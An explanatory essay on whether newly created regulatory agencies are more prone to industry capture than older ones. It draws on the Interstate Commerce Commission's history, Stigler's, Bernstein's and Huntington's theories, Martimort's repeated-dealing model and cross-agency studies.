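# Are Newly Created Regulators More Vulnerable to Capture Than Established Ones?

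## What is regulatory capture, and what counts as a new regulator?

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency meant to serve the public comes to serve the industry it oversees. The idea took its modern form in the United States between the 1950s and the 1970s. Political scientists developed it in studies of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated the railroads. The Chicago economist George Stigler then argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Commentators have since blamed capture for the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and many smaller failures.

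Legislatures often respond to a disaster or a new technology by creating an agency or giving an existing one a new job, so it matters in practice whether young agencies are more exposed to capture than old ones. Artificial intelligence is the current case. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, argues that fast innovation, the information gap between firms and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few companies make AI regulation prone to capture. Scholars disagree about when in an agency's life the danger is greatest, partly because people use "capture" to mean several different things.

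### A working definition

In the essay collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define regulation as captured when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly steers it away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. A single bad decision, or a rule that happens to benefit firms, does not meet this definition.

Capture can weaken regulation as well as add to it. Stigler and his followers worried mostly about established firms using rules to keep competitors out of a market. Carpenter and Moss think that in recent decades firms have more often got rules weakened or left unenforced, which they call corrosive capture.

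Capture also varies in degree. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the concluding chapter of Moss and Carpenter's volume, distinguishes "strong" from "weak" capture using a regulation's benefits (B), its costs (K) and the loss that capture causes (C). The regulation is worth having if B − K reaches some threshold η. Capture is strong if it brings B − K − C below η, so that the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Otherwise it is weak. An agency can therefore favour industry heavily and still be worth keeping if the benefits of its work are large enough.

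### Four things that look like capture

In statutory capture, industry shapes an agency's founding law so that the agency favours the industry even when officials apply the law faithfully. Carpenter and Moss count this as a form of capture, but it needs separate treatment here because the agency's age did not cause it. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012) describes such an agency as "simply carrying out its defective mandate". A subtler version is the dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate it. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill, had one. Its officials put energy production first, and many observers called that capture. According to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan found instead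 that this priority had broad public support.

Political reversal happens when elected officials weaken or redirect an agency. During the 1980s, many observers thought the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put industry ahead of the environment. In *Protecting the Public Interest*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Bagley (2010) attributed much of this to President Reagan's well-known views and quoted two political scientists who described the EPA as "not so much captured by industry as donated to it". Political reversal is not always easy to distinguish from capture. Shapiro points out that a president may appoint hostile administrators out of sincere belief in small government, to reward business backers, or for both reasons.

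A lack of resources can also weaken a regulator. Bagley's example is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which was chronically short of staff and no match for the firms it regulated. Shapiro treats budget cuts as a method of capture, because legislators friendly to business support them and firms benefit from the weaker enforcement that follows. He and a co-author looked at five health and safety agencies and found that only the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received significant budget increases since 1980, although the agencies' duties had grown. Yet in *Old and New Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, Shapiro distinguishes regulators whom industry has co-opted from willing regulators hobbled by procedure and budget cuts, because the remedies differ. Conflict-of-interest rules don't help an agency that cannot afford inspectors. It seems better to reserve "capture" for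 co-opted regulators and treat a lack of resources as a weakness that makes an agency more vulnerable to it.

Capture is hardest to distinguish from an honest policy judgment that happens to suit industry. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, then in its first year, declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Later economists made this one of the best-known examples of a new regulator being captured, with established stations shutting out rivals. Moss and a co-author, Jonathan Decker, reviewed the record and found essentially no evidence for that account, so the decision was probably not capture. Radio engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose spectrum. Broadcasters were split, and some were among the strongest supporters of expansion.

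### How industry gains influence

The crudest means of capture is material reward. Investigators documented bribery and lavish gifts from the oil industry at the MMS. Illegal payments are probably rare in the United States, though, and Moss and Carpenter think unspoken bargains are far more typical. In these, the reward may be campaign contributions to the politicians who oversee an agency, or future jobs.

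Jobs can contribute to capture through the revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the firms it regulates. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left for a senior post at Comcast, a company the commission regulates, little more than a year after casting pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions. Carpenter and Moss describe this as a case where capture is plausible but unproven. Officials also arrive from industry, bringing its outlook and their friendships there, and former officials who become lobbyists know whom to contact. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010.

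Industry can also capture an agency through information, without offering any reward. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how participants can swamp an agency with complex material until few outsiders can follow its decisions. More broadly, information capture occurs when an agency depends on the industry for facts and expertise, and its staff come to understand problems as the industry presents them. Wagner and two colleagues later examined 39 EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants. Before the agency published a proposal, business groups had on average 84 informal contacts with it per rule, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups. Shapiro, who reports these figures, adds that the EPA mostly changed its rules in industry's favor, and that the number of weakening changes rose with the number of industry comments. This suggests that the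 comments had an effect, but firms presumably also comment most on the rules they find most objectionable, and other studies have found no such effect.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of equal length. This suggests that firms were not capturing regulators by submitting more evidence than everyone else. Part of the gap may reflect a division of labour, since trade associations usually speak for industry and can supply the legal and governmental references that individual firms leave out. Firms also have other ways to reach officials, such as lobbying and congressional testimony, that written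 comments do not record.

Cultural capture is even harder to observe. Officials adopt the industry's outlook through shared background, status or social ties, without any bribe or threat. Kwak cites experiments in psychology and economics which found that people trust members of their own group more and defer to people of high status even when that status is irrelevant. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff preparing the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). An employee of the institution's existing government regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive who had taken the employee for one of the visitors.

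Finally, an industry may threaten an agency's budget or its existence. Two federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), depended on fees from the institutions they supervised, which could change regulators by switching charters. Strict supervision could therefore cost an agency its income. Bagley blames this arrangement for much of the laxity at both agencies before the financial crisis. Threats can also be legal or political. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó 2006), a survey of the economics literature, covers models of such coercive pressure alongside models of revolving doors and lobbying with information.

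### What would prove it

Carpenter and Moss set out what a convincing claim of capture has to contain:

- a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one specific enough that a critic could show it to be wrong;
- evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted;
- evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

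Critics who allege capture usually don't establish the last item. They show that an industry had a motive or that it benefited, and infer the rest. But almost any regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will nearly always find some, as the economist Roger Noll warned.

Lenient decisions are weak evidence of capture for the same reason. In the 1990s a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on a credit card. During the case, the OCC proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, so the bank had to follow only the law of South Dakota, where its card business was based. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and Citibank won. Although this looks like capture, Kwak, a critic of the banks, concedes that an official could sincerely have believed that freeing lenders from fifty sets of state fee rules would make credit cheaper. A later disaster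 doesn't prove capture either, because a reasonable policy can turn out badly.

A staff list full of former industry employees shows an opportunity for capture, and perhaps sympathy for the industry, but it doesn't prove capture because it doesn't show what the agency would have done with different people. Bagley's test is whether the agency would have done its duty more zealously without pressure from the firms it regulates. Applying it requires something like comparing how officials with and without industry backgrounds decided similar cases. Hiring from industry may even reduce an agency's dependence on firms for technical knowledge.

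Such a strict standard faces real objections. Wallach notes that perhaps no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss themselves name the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline market, as the nearest candidate, but they find proof elusive even there. The main difficulty is establishing what the public interest is. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the intent of the statute as a benchmark. This is workable, but it would clear an agency that faithfully carries out a law the industry wrote, and it helps little when an agency has a dual mandate with conflicting goals. Shapiro proposes a lower bar, under which capture is presumed whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that industry favours, and the agency can then defend itself. He reasons that most protective statutes require as much protection as is reasonable, while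 firms usually want less.

Under a strict test, researchers will tend to find more capture among old agencies than young ones, even if the true rates are equal. Capture has to be consistent or repeated, and a two-year-old agency has had little time to show a repeated pattern. Older agencies have also left behind more archives, lawsuits and official inquiries in which someone might find proof of industry's intent.

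### Three kinds of new regulator

An agency can reasonably count as new for about its first ten years, though what it started with probably matters as much as its age.

Some new regulators have no predecessor. When Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, for example, no federal body had regulated railroad rates before. Such an agency starts without files, precedents or trained staff of its own, and the industry holds much of the information it needs.

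Others are carved out of older bodies. Before 2010, four main federal regulators supervised American banks, and none had consumer protection as its primary mandate. The Dodd-Frank Act moved their consumer protection work into the CFPB. A carved-out agency inherits rules and experienced staff, and may also inherit the staff's habits and friendships. This group includes replacement agencies. The US Interior Department broke up the MMS after the Deepwater Horizon spill, and France replaced its medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

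An old regulator can also receive an entirely new mandate. The FDA had existed for about a century when a 2009 law gave it authority over tobacco. It had a scientific staff and a strong reputation, but it had never supervised the tobacco industry in this way. Philip Morris had lobbied for the law, possibly, as Wallach suggests, to make life harder for smaller competitors. Counting the FDA as simply "old" in this case would overlook both the new mandate and the lobbying behind it.

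### Making a fair comparison

If a young agency is softer on its industry than an old one, age is only one possible reason. A fair comparison has to hold several others as constant as possible.

The first factor is the industry, since some industries are richer, better organised or harder to understand than others. In his chapter of the Carpenter and Moss volume, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar finds that three public health agencies, including the FDA, kept more independence from the firms they regulated than the federal firearms bureau kept from gun dealers. He attributes the difference to the scientific expertise and reputation that the health agencies had built. The bureau is also the youngest of the four, which could make age look like the cause.

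The period studied matters because the same agency behaves differently under different governments. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied federal mine-safety enforcement and found that it changed with political leadership and grew more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. An agency whose first decade falls under a president hostile to regulation may look captured when its weak enforcement only reflects that president's policies.

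A regulator's founding law can matter more than its age. The OCC dates from 1863 and the OTS from 1989, yet Bagley traces the failings of both to their dependence on fees. The most useful comparisons therefore set a new regulator beside an older one that oversaw similar firms, in the same years, under a similar statute. Close matches are scarce because legislators usually create a new agency in order to change the law. Governments also sometimes abolish the agencies that fail worst, as they did the MMS and the OTS, so the old regulators that survive are not a fair sample of all that have existed. Moss and Carpenter add that different causes can produce results that look the same, which is a reason to trace how decisions were made as well as count them.

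Two factors that tend to vary with an agency's age may explain what looks like an effect of age itself. One is the salience of appointments, meaning how much attention the public, the press and legislators pay to who runs the agency. The first head of a new agency may attract more scrutiny than the ninth. The other is whether the agency has a history of open conflict with its industry. An old agency has had decades to fight its industry or reach an accommodation with it. Separating the effects of these factors from the effect of age requires cases that break the usual pattern, such as a new agency whose leaders few people notice, or an old one that has never had a serious quarrel with the firms it supervises.

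## Does theory expect capture early or late in a regulator's life?

Some economists and historians expect an industry to capture its regulator at or before the founding, because the industry helps to write the law. Some American political scientists writing in the 1950s and 1960s thought instead that agencies tend to begin by fighting their industry and gradually come to favour it. Both sides drew heavily on the history of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). They largely agree that the ICC favoured the railroads by the 1930s, but disagree about its early years.

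### Capture at the founding

The best-known argument for early capture comes from Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*. He starts from the government's power to compel people, which firms lack. An industry can use that power to raise its profits, mainly by getting subsidies, keeping out new competitors, hampering substitute products or having the government fix prices. Established firms often prefer keeping out competitors to receiving subsidies, since new firms would enter to share the money. In return, the industry gives politicians votes and resources such as campaign contributions. Voters rarely stop this exchange because a rule that costs each of them a few dollars is not worth studying, even though it may be worth millions to a handful of firms.

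Stigler drew part of his evidence from US state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks threatened the railroads less because the average rail journey was longer. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. The pattern suggests that the railroads influenced these laws, although farmers evidently did too.

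Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, which makes sense because his theory doesn't require an agency to change sides. He compared criticising the ICC for favouring railroads to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. This is statutory capture, and it implies that an agency's age makes no difference. An industry that acquired its regulator should benefit in the first year and in the fiftieth. The Civil Aeronautics Board fits this well. Stigler wrote that it had not let a single new trunk airline start up since its creation in 1938.

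Stigler's evidence on the ICC is less helpful. In his dissertation, *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, Weingast (1978) objects that Stigler tested his theory only against a straw man, the idea that regulation exists to protect the public. Data from the 1920s and 1930s show the commission protecting existing carriers from trucks, but by then it was more than thirty years old, and the data would look the same if it had served the public at first and been captured later.

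Stigler also claimed too much, a fault that an anniversary essay in ProMarket puts first among his article's five core weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, now defends a less absolute version of it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his point that even rules with real safety benefits can help large firms against small ones. For example, a big company can absorb the cost of required drug testing more easily than a small innovator can. Established firms may therefore gain from a law they never asked for.

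The historian Gabriel Kolko had already made a similar case about the ICC in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965). He argued that many railroad executives wanted federal regulation, whereas the traditional account held that angry farmers and merchants had forced it on them. Railroads had repeatedly agreed to keep rates up, but the agreements kept collapsing as members secretly cut prices. Federal regulation offered a way to enforce these agreements and some protection from hostile state legislatures. Economic research by Robert Spann and Edward Erickson, cited in *The Behavior of Regulatory Commissions* (Zellner 1974), supports his argument. It found that the ICC's main early effect was to stabilise the railroad cartels and stop long-haul rates from falling to competitive levels.

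The railroads' conduct is harder to fit into Kolko's account. *The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington 1952) describes how the railroads and the courts severely hampered the commission for its first two decades. An industry that had obtained the regulator it wanted would have had less reason to fight it. Kolko's defenders can reply that the railroads were divided, or that they wanted federal regulation in principle but disliked particular parts of it. Huntington also quotes Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became US attorney general. In the 1890s Olney expected the commission to end up as "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". People who suspect early capture often quote this remark, but Olney was predicting what the commission would become, so it fits late capture at least as well.

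Others think the commission was too hard on the railroads. The Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads* reports an argument by a writer named Longman that commissioners often gave in to farmers and other groups demanding low rates, and that real rail rates fell steeply after 1897. But inflation caused part of that fall, and the ICC could not prescribe maximum rates until 1906, so the first decade of falling rates is weak evidence of how strict it was. Overall, the early ICC looks more like a weak agency than a captured one. Some railroads found it useful, but the record doesn't show that the industry consistently steered its decisions.

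Terry Moe's essay "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989) gave a subtler reason to expect trouble from the start. An industry that fails to prevent an agency's creation can still do it a lot of damage. Passing a law in the United States usually requires compromise, so the losers get to bargain over the agency's design, and they have good reason to ask for divided authority, slow procedures and easy appeals. The winners can also weaken the agency by writing detailed rules that a hostile president can't easily change, because their opponents may control the government after the next election. Those rules then get in the way of friendly officials as well.

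One of Moe's examples is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Under its 1970 founding law, the Labor Department sets workplace safety standards, an institute in a different department does the research, and an independent commission hears employers' appeals. Another example is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which at first generally had to invite outside bodies to draft its safety standards before it could write its own.

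Virginia's first railroad commission is an older and starker example. Zellner describes an 1877 bill that would have let the commission set reasonable rates, but the legislature passed a version that let it only supervise and recommend. Railroad interests defeated every later attempt to strengthen it, until a constitutional convention in 1901–1902 designed a new body. The old commission did little to protect shippers for 25 years, but it's not clear that its officials ever had much power to use in the railroads' favor. In cases like this, the statute causes the failure, and appointing commissioners with greater independence would not have fixed it.

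### What a young agency lacks

Even with a sound law, a new agency has practical problems, most obviously a lack of information. An agency with no predecessor and no inspection records or past price data of its own may have only the industry's figures to use, so it can fall into information capture without any bad faith.

A new agency that needs experts quickly will be tempted to hire them from the firms it regulates. The alternative is to appoint outsiders and wait for them to learn. *The Novice Administrative State* (2022) suggests that American politicians mostly appointed outsiders. It covers every member appointed to five federal commissions, including the ICC and the Federal Trade Commission, between 1887 and 1935. Until at least the late 1920s, political and regional balance mattered more in these appointments than prior expertise. Politicians expected commissioners to gain experience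 by investigating one subject for years. Appointing outsiders probably lowers the risk of cultural capture at first, but it leaves a young agency more dependent on firms to explain the business.

A young agency also has no precedents. Its founding law is often vague, and nobody knows how much of its work the courts will uphold. Huntington, for example, lists five Supreme Court cases from 1892 to 1897 among the obstacles to the ICC's early work. Zellner, summarising the political scientist Marver Bernstein, writes that new commissioners tend to respond to this uncertainty with strict, court-like procedures. These procedures are slow and suit firms that can afford good lawyers.

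Age can also make a regulator harder to pressure, because a reputation takes time to build. A regulator that judges and legislators respect can survive an unpopular decision more easily than one they have barely heard of. After 1906, when the ICC was about twenty years old, it received a steady stream of new powers, and Huntington finds that the courts began to treat it with more respect.

The claim that young agencies lack allies is less convincing. An agency founded after a scandal or a long campaign may have more allies in its first year than it ever will again, as the ICC did among farmers and shippers. But it usually lacks lasting support, such as legislators who know its work well and will defend its budget after the campaign ends.

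Another weakness may have more to do with the industry's age than with the agency's. Bernstein observed in *The Regulatory Process* (1961) that when an industry's technology is unstable and relatively untested, regulating the industry can become hard or impossible to distinguish from promoting it. New agencies often oversee new industries, so this problem could easily be mistaken for an effect of the agency's youth. An old agency that took on the same technology might have the same difficulty.

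These practical weaknesses lead to a different prediction from Stigler's. If inexperience is the problem, the risk of capture should shrink as the agency collects data, trains its own staff and wins cases. If the industry acquired the agency through its founding law, experience won't help and may make the agency better at serving the industry.

### Capture in old age

The case for late capture begins with Huntington's article on the ICC. He argued that any agency needs more political support than opposition to keep its powers and budget. When the strength of the groups around it changes, the agency has to find new supporters or decline.

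Until the First World War, the ICC's support came mainly from the farmers and shippers who had campaigned for it. With President Theodore Roosevelt's help, they won the Hepburn Act of 1906, which gave the commission power over maximum rates. Its power peaked over the following decade, when it had public and presidential backing. That support then faded, partly because the commission had succeeded in ending the worst forms of discrimination between customers, so shippers lost interest. Farmers lost political weight as cities grew, and the presidents of the 1920s were less enthusiastic about restrictive regulation. Meanwhile, the railroads had decided it was wiser to live with the commission than to fight it. The commission's duties were also expanding, and it needed the railroads' cooperation to carry them out.

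The commission turned to the railroads for support, and Huntington documents the results. In its 1932 annual report, the commission admitted that the demand to regulate trucks came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum charges rather than maximum ones. The ICC backed regulation anyway, and Congress gave it authority over trucks in 1935 and over inland barges in 1940. Barge companies did badly under the commission, which took until July 1948 to decide complaints about barge rates that dated from the mid-1930s. In 1950 its bureau for water carriers and freight forwarders had 21 employees, about one per cent of the staff.

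The railroads defended the commission in return. In 1950 the president proposed giving administrative power in several commissions to chairmen he would choose. After railroad witnesses dominated the hearings, the Senate rejected the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13. Nearly identical plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission survived. But the Senate also narrowly rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission, so railroad lobbying may not fully explain the ICC vote.

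This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most allegations of capture, because it covers what the industry wanted, how it pressed for it and a long run of decisions in its favour. But Congress was partly responsible for the turn towards the railroads. The Transportation Act of 1920 instructed the ICC to set rates that would give the railroads as a whole a fair return on their property, so an official who took more care of railroad profits after that date was, to some extent, obeying the law. An industry can get a statute rewritten late in an agency's life as well as shape it at the start, and if the railroads were behind the 1920 provision, it would count as statutory capture in the agency's thirty-third year.

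In Huntington's account, dependence on the railroads kept the ICC strong for two decades and then weakened it. The railroads lost political influence as trucks, barges and aircraft took their business, and the commission had alienated these newer carriers. The Supreme Court upheld the commission in about 93 per cent of cases in 1936–1940 and in 74 per cent in 1946–1950. Huntington wanted to abolish it as an independent agency and move its work to the Commerce Department. In *The ICC Re-examined*, he noted that even Williams, a critic who objected to this proposal, did not defend the commission's existence as such.

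Bernstein turned this kind of history into a general theory in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He described four phases in the life of a regulatory commission, which Zellner sets out as follows:

- **Gestation.** Organised groups press for a law. The law that eventually passes is usually unclear, which leaves the commissioners to work out what the agency should do.
- **Youth.** The commission is in the public eye and has a crusading spirit. Commissioners start cases on their own initiative and try out new methods.
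- **Maturity.** The original problem fades from public attention. The commission now struggles to keep its budget without the industry's help, and its work settles into routine.
- **Old age.** The commission protects existing arrangements. Its budget shrinks, it can't hire enough people to clear its backlog, and it may stay in this state for many years.

An agency's passage from youth to maturity matters most for capture. Legislators decide its budget every year, and after a while the industry may be the only group still speaking up for it. An official who wants the agency to survive will then find it risky to offend the industry, even if nobody offers a bribe. Later writers have asked whether an outside constituency can prevent this, as the political scientist Paul Sabatier suggested.

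Bernstein's theory sets no fixed length for its phases, so it's hard to say how long an agency must stay vigorous before it counts as evidence against him. Scholars also disagree about whether the theory allows agencies to recover. In Zellner's reading, a new law can give an old commission new duties and a bigger budget, and start the cycle again. Weingast reads the theory as a one-way decline and criticises it for failing to explain agencies that recover. Bernstein himself became more careful. In 1961 he wrote that the claim that industries capture their regulators "gains some credence partly by repetition", and complained that scholars had rarely published detailed studies of it.

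The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that a government bureau changes as the people in it change. In his account, enthusiasts usually start a bureau, and fast growth then attracts ambitious people, whom he called "climbers". When growth slows, there are fewer promotions, so some climbers leave and more of those who remain become "conservers", who mainly want to keep the position they have. Rules pile up, and leaders care more about the bureau's survival than about its original purpose. Downs thought that rapid growth or high staff turnover could interrupt this process.

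An old agency can be conservative in this way without being captured. It might keep enforcing strict rules that the industry hates simply because it always has. But conservers dislike trouble, and much of a regulator's trouble comes from the firms it oversees. Ageing staff therefore probably make an agency easier to capture, though they don't determine who will capture it.

### How repeated dealing can sustain a bargain

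Fading attention and tired officials can explain why an agency stops resisting industry, but not how officials and firms could sustain a secret exchange of favours for years when neither can trust the other. Mahoney (2025), in *The Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, observes that Stigler treated regulation as essentially a one-off purchase. In practice, the relationship between a regulator and an industry often resembles a long-term contract whose terms the parties keep adjusting.

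Martimort (1999), in *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, models capture as the product of repeated interaction. The model has three parties: a regulated firm, a regulator and the "political principal" the regulator works for, such as a legislature. In the standard set-up, the firm knows its own costs, the regulator sometimes discovers them, and the legislature relies on the regulator's report. If the regulator discovers that costs are low and reports it, the legislature can order lower prices. If the regulator keeps quiet instead, the firm keeps the extra profit and can afford to share some of it with the regulator.

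Such a bargain is illegal, so neither side can enforce it in court. A regulator who stays silent can't sue for the promised reward, and a firm can't sue a regulator who accepts a favour and then tells the truth. Earlier models mostly treated the bargain as enforceable anyway and assumed a "transaction cost", meaning that some of the value is lost when it passes from the firm to the regulator. Martimort explains that cost by requiring the bargain to be self-enforcing. Each side must expect to lose more from the end of the relationship than it would gain by cheating, which limits how much the two can exchange.

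In a simple example, with illustrative numbers that do not come from Martimort, a firm gives an official favours worth 10 each year in return for leniency. In any year, the official can accept the favour and then expose the firm anyway. Doing so brings a one-off gain of 20, perhaps through a promotion, but the firm never offers anything again.

The official's choice depends on a discount factor, δ, which measures how much a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit today. If δ is 0.5, next year's 10 is worth 5 now, the following year's is worth 2.5, and so on. All future favours together are worth

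10δ / (1 − δ).

The official stays loyal to the firm if this is at least 20, which requires δ to be two-thirds or more.

| Discount factor | Value today of all future favours | One-off gain from exposing the firm | What the official does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | Exposes the firm |
| 0.9 | 90 | 20 | Stays lenient |

Patience is only part of what δ measures. It also reflects the chance that the relationship will continue. If the patient official in the second row has a 40 per cent chance each year of leaving the job, the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.54. Future favours are then worth only about 12, and the official exposes the firm. Job rotation and fixed terms can therefore break up a corrupt relationship even if they do nothing for anyone's character. (The firm has to pass a similar test, since it can stop paying once it has got what it wanted.)

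The legislature can respond by giving the regulator less discretion to decide things case by case. If detailed rules settle most of what matters to the firm, the firm will pay less for an official's leniency. Suppose the firm in the example now offers only 2 a year. Even at a discount factor of 0.9, future favours are worth just 18, and the bargain fails. But tight rules also prevent an honest regulator from making good use of what it learns. An ageing agency might therefore become more rigid because legislators are guarding against capture. An observer could easily mistake this for the loss of energy that Bernstein described.

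Repeated dealings alone don't delay capture. In the example, a patient official would accept the deal on the first day. Capture follows a life cycle only if something changes as the agency ages. Officials and firms may need time to learn whether they can trust each other, and so begin with small favours. Both sides also have fewer future gains to protect when a new agency might not survive the next election. In Martimort's model, the long-run result depends on how patient all three parties are and on what they know, so the theory doesn't imply that every old agency will end up captured.

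Later work on jobs after government makes the timing even less certain. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, find that a firm may do better by promising a regulator a future job than by paying a hidden bribe, because everyone can see that the firm rewards lenient officials. In an earlier version of the paper, De Chiara and Schwarz added that this needs no explicit agreement and can become a norm across an industry. Trust between a firm and an agency may take years to build, but a firm can bring a reputation from its dealings with older agencies, so officials at a new agency could know from the start that firms in the industry reward leniency.

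The relationship may also depend more on politicians than on the agency. Mahoney argues that until about 1970, powerful committee chairs in Congress, who held their posts by seniority, could exchange favours with regulated industries over long periods. Reforms in the 1970s weakened the chairs, and Congress then found it harder to maintain regulation that protected cartels. The Civil Aeronautics Board was forty years old when Congress voted to open up the airline market in 1978. If Mahoney is right, the vote reflected the end of the industry's relationship with senior legislators and had little to do with the agency's age.

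### Where the theories conflict

The two sides mostly describe different channels of capture, so they disagree less than they seem to. Founding laws and a lack of expertise matter most early on, while long relationships and fading attention matter more later. An agency could be vulnerable both early and late, with its best years in between. The ICC roughly fits this pattern. It was weak until 1906, powerful for about a decade, and increasingly close to the railroads after 1920.

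Stigler's and Bernstein's theories conflict mainly over who wanted the agency and whom it helped at first. Stigler's requires the industry to benefit from early on, while Bernstein's requires a period in which the agency acts against the industry. Both can't be true of the same agency, but each may be true of some agencies, as James Q. Wilson's work on the politics of founding laws suggests. Researchers could also test each explanation by checking its consequences.

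| Explanation | What the early years should look like | What should happen later | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry obtains the law (Stigler, Kolko) | Firms lobby for the agency and gain from its first decisions | Firms keep gaining while their political support lasts | Most firms oppose the law and lose from early decisions |
| Opponents weaken the design (Moe) | Divided powers, slow procedures, few finished rules | Little improves until legislators change the law | The agency becomes effective under the same law |
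| Inexperience | Heavy use of industry data and staff, frequent defeats in court | Dependence and defeats both decline | Dependence stays high despite years of experience |
| Support fades (Huntington, Bernstein) | Open conflict with the industry | Enforcement weakens as attention falls, and firms defend the agency's budget | Enforcement stays strong after attention falls |
| Repeated dealing (Martimort) | Few favours while the parties are unsure of each other | More leniency where officials expect to stay, or tighter rules to prevent it | Officials who expect to stay are no more lenient than those about to leave |

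Evidence from a single period usually can't show which of these explanations is right. Weingast notes that the two main theories both predict the industry will eventually dominate, so finding a friendly regulator at one moment doesn't distinguish between them. A researcher has to track the benefits of regulation over the agency's whole life. Even then, enforcement might decline because firms have started to comply, and industry support for an agency might rise because firms have got used to it.

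In Weingast's alternative model, politicians respond to whichever groups are currently rewarding them, whatever the agency's age. An agency will serve consumers or workers as long as large numbers of them vote with the issue in mind, and will turn to the industry when they stop. Voters' interest tends to fade, which is why agencies often seem to decline with age. If Weingast is right, an old agency should recover when voters start to care about its work again, and a young one should turn to the industry early if its subject quickly drops out of the news.

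## Do comparisons across agencies show that age matters?

To test the effect of age, some researchers have followed a few agencies over many years, while others have compared agencies of different ages over the same period. The samples are small, and most of the studies measure something easier to observe than capture, such as an agency's budget. On the whole, the studies don't show that industries gradually capture ageing regulators, or that new regulators are especially easy to capture.

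### American agencies over time

Meier and Plumlee's *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (1978) is the most direct test of Bernstein's life cycle. It follows eight regulatory agencies over their whole lives and looks at three things Bernstein expected to change with age: political support, relations with interest groups, and rigidity. The agencies did not necessarily lose political support as they got older, and they did not become more captured or more rigid.

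Following each agency from its founding is a good design because it compares the same agency, in the same industry, at different ages. But the study covers only eight agencies. Its result is better evidence against the claim that every agency is captured as it ages than against the claim that ageing makes capture more likely, since some agencies would escape capture even if the second claim were true. The result is also of little use for testing Stigler's theory, because an agency that had favoured its industry from the first year would show no increase in capture either.

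Withane (1988), in *A Cycle of Organizational Strategy*, also used records of eight American regulatory agencies over time, and found a cycle from defensive strategies to analytical ones and then to growth. This is nearly the reverse of Bernstein's order, in which an agency starts bold and ends up guarding what it has. Growth isn't proof of good regulation, though, as the ICC's expansion into trucks and barges showed.

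Weingast looked for signs of capture in the money that Congress gave to agencies. Courts can overturn a regulation unless the agency has substantial evidence for it. An agency with its own researchers can produce that evidence, while one without them has to rely on what organised groups submit. If Congress wants an agency to serve the wider public, it should therefore pay for research. Spending on enforcement is less revealing because a cartel also needs someone to enforce its rules. Each theory of capture then makes a different prediction:

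| Theory | What should happen to the research budget |
|---|---|
| Industry obtains the agency | It grows more slowly than the rest of the budget from the start |
| Life cycle | It is adequate at first and then steadily declines |
| Weingast's model | It grows faster than most of the budget while consumers or workers stay politically active |

Weingast applied this test to consumer products, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. He judged his own model the best fit in every area except food and drugs, where none of the theories worked. The new Consumer Product Safety Commission and Occupational Safety and Health Administration responded both to industry and to organised consumers or workers. The much older Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had mainly benefited producers, but its policy changed after consumer groups became active and Congress intervened.

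The FTC's recovery is the most useful of these findings on age, because one clear recovery refutes any version of the life-cycle theory in which old agencies never recover. But Weingast deliberately chose agencies that were new or had recently revived, so his cases can't show how often recovery happens. He also had too little data to track how the new agencies changed as they aged. His budget table for the product safety commission covers only three fiscal years. In its first four years, that commission issued two standards under its main law, for swimming pool slides and architectural glass, which left few decisions to compare with the budgets.

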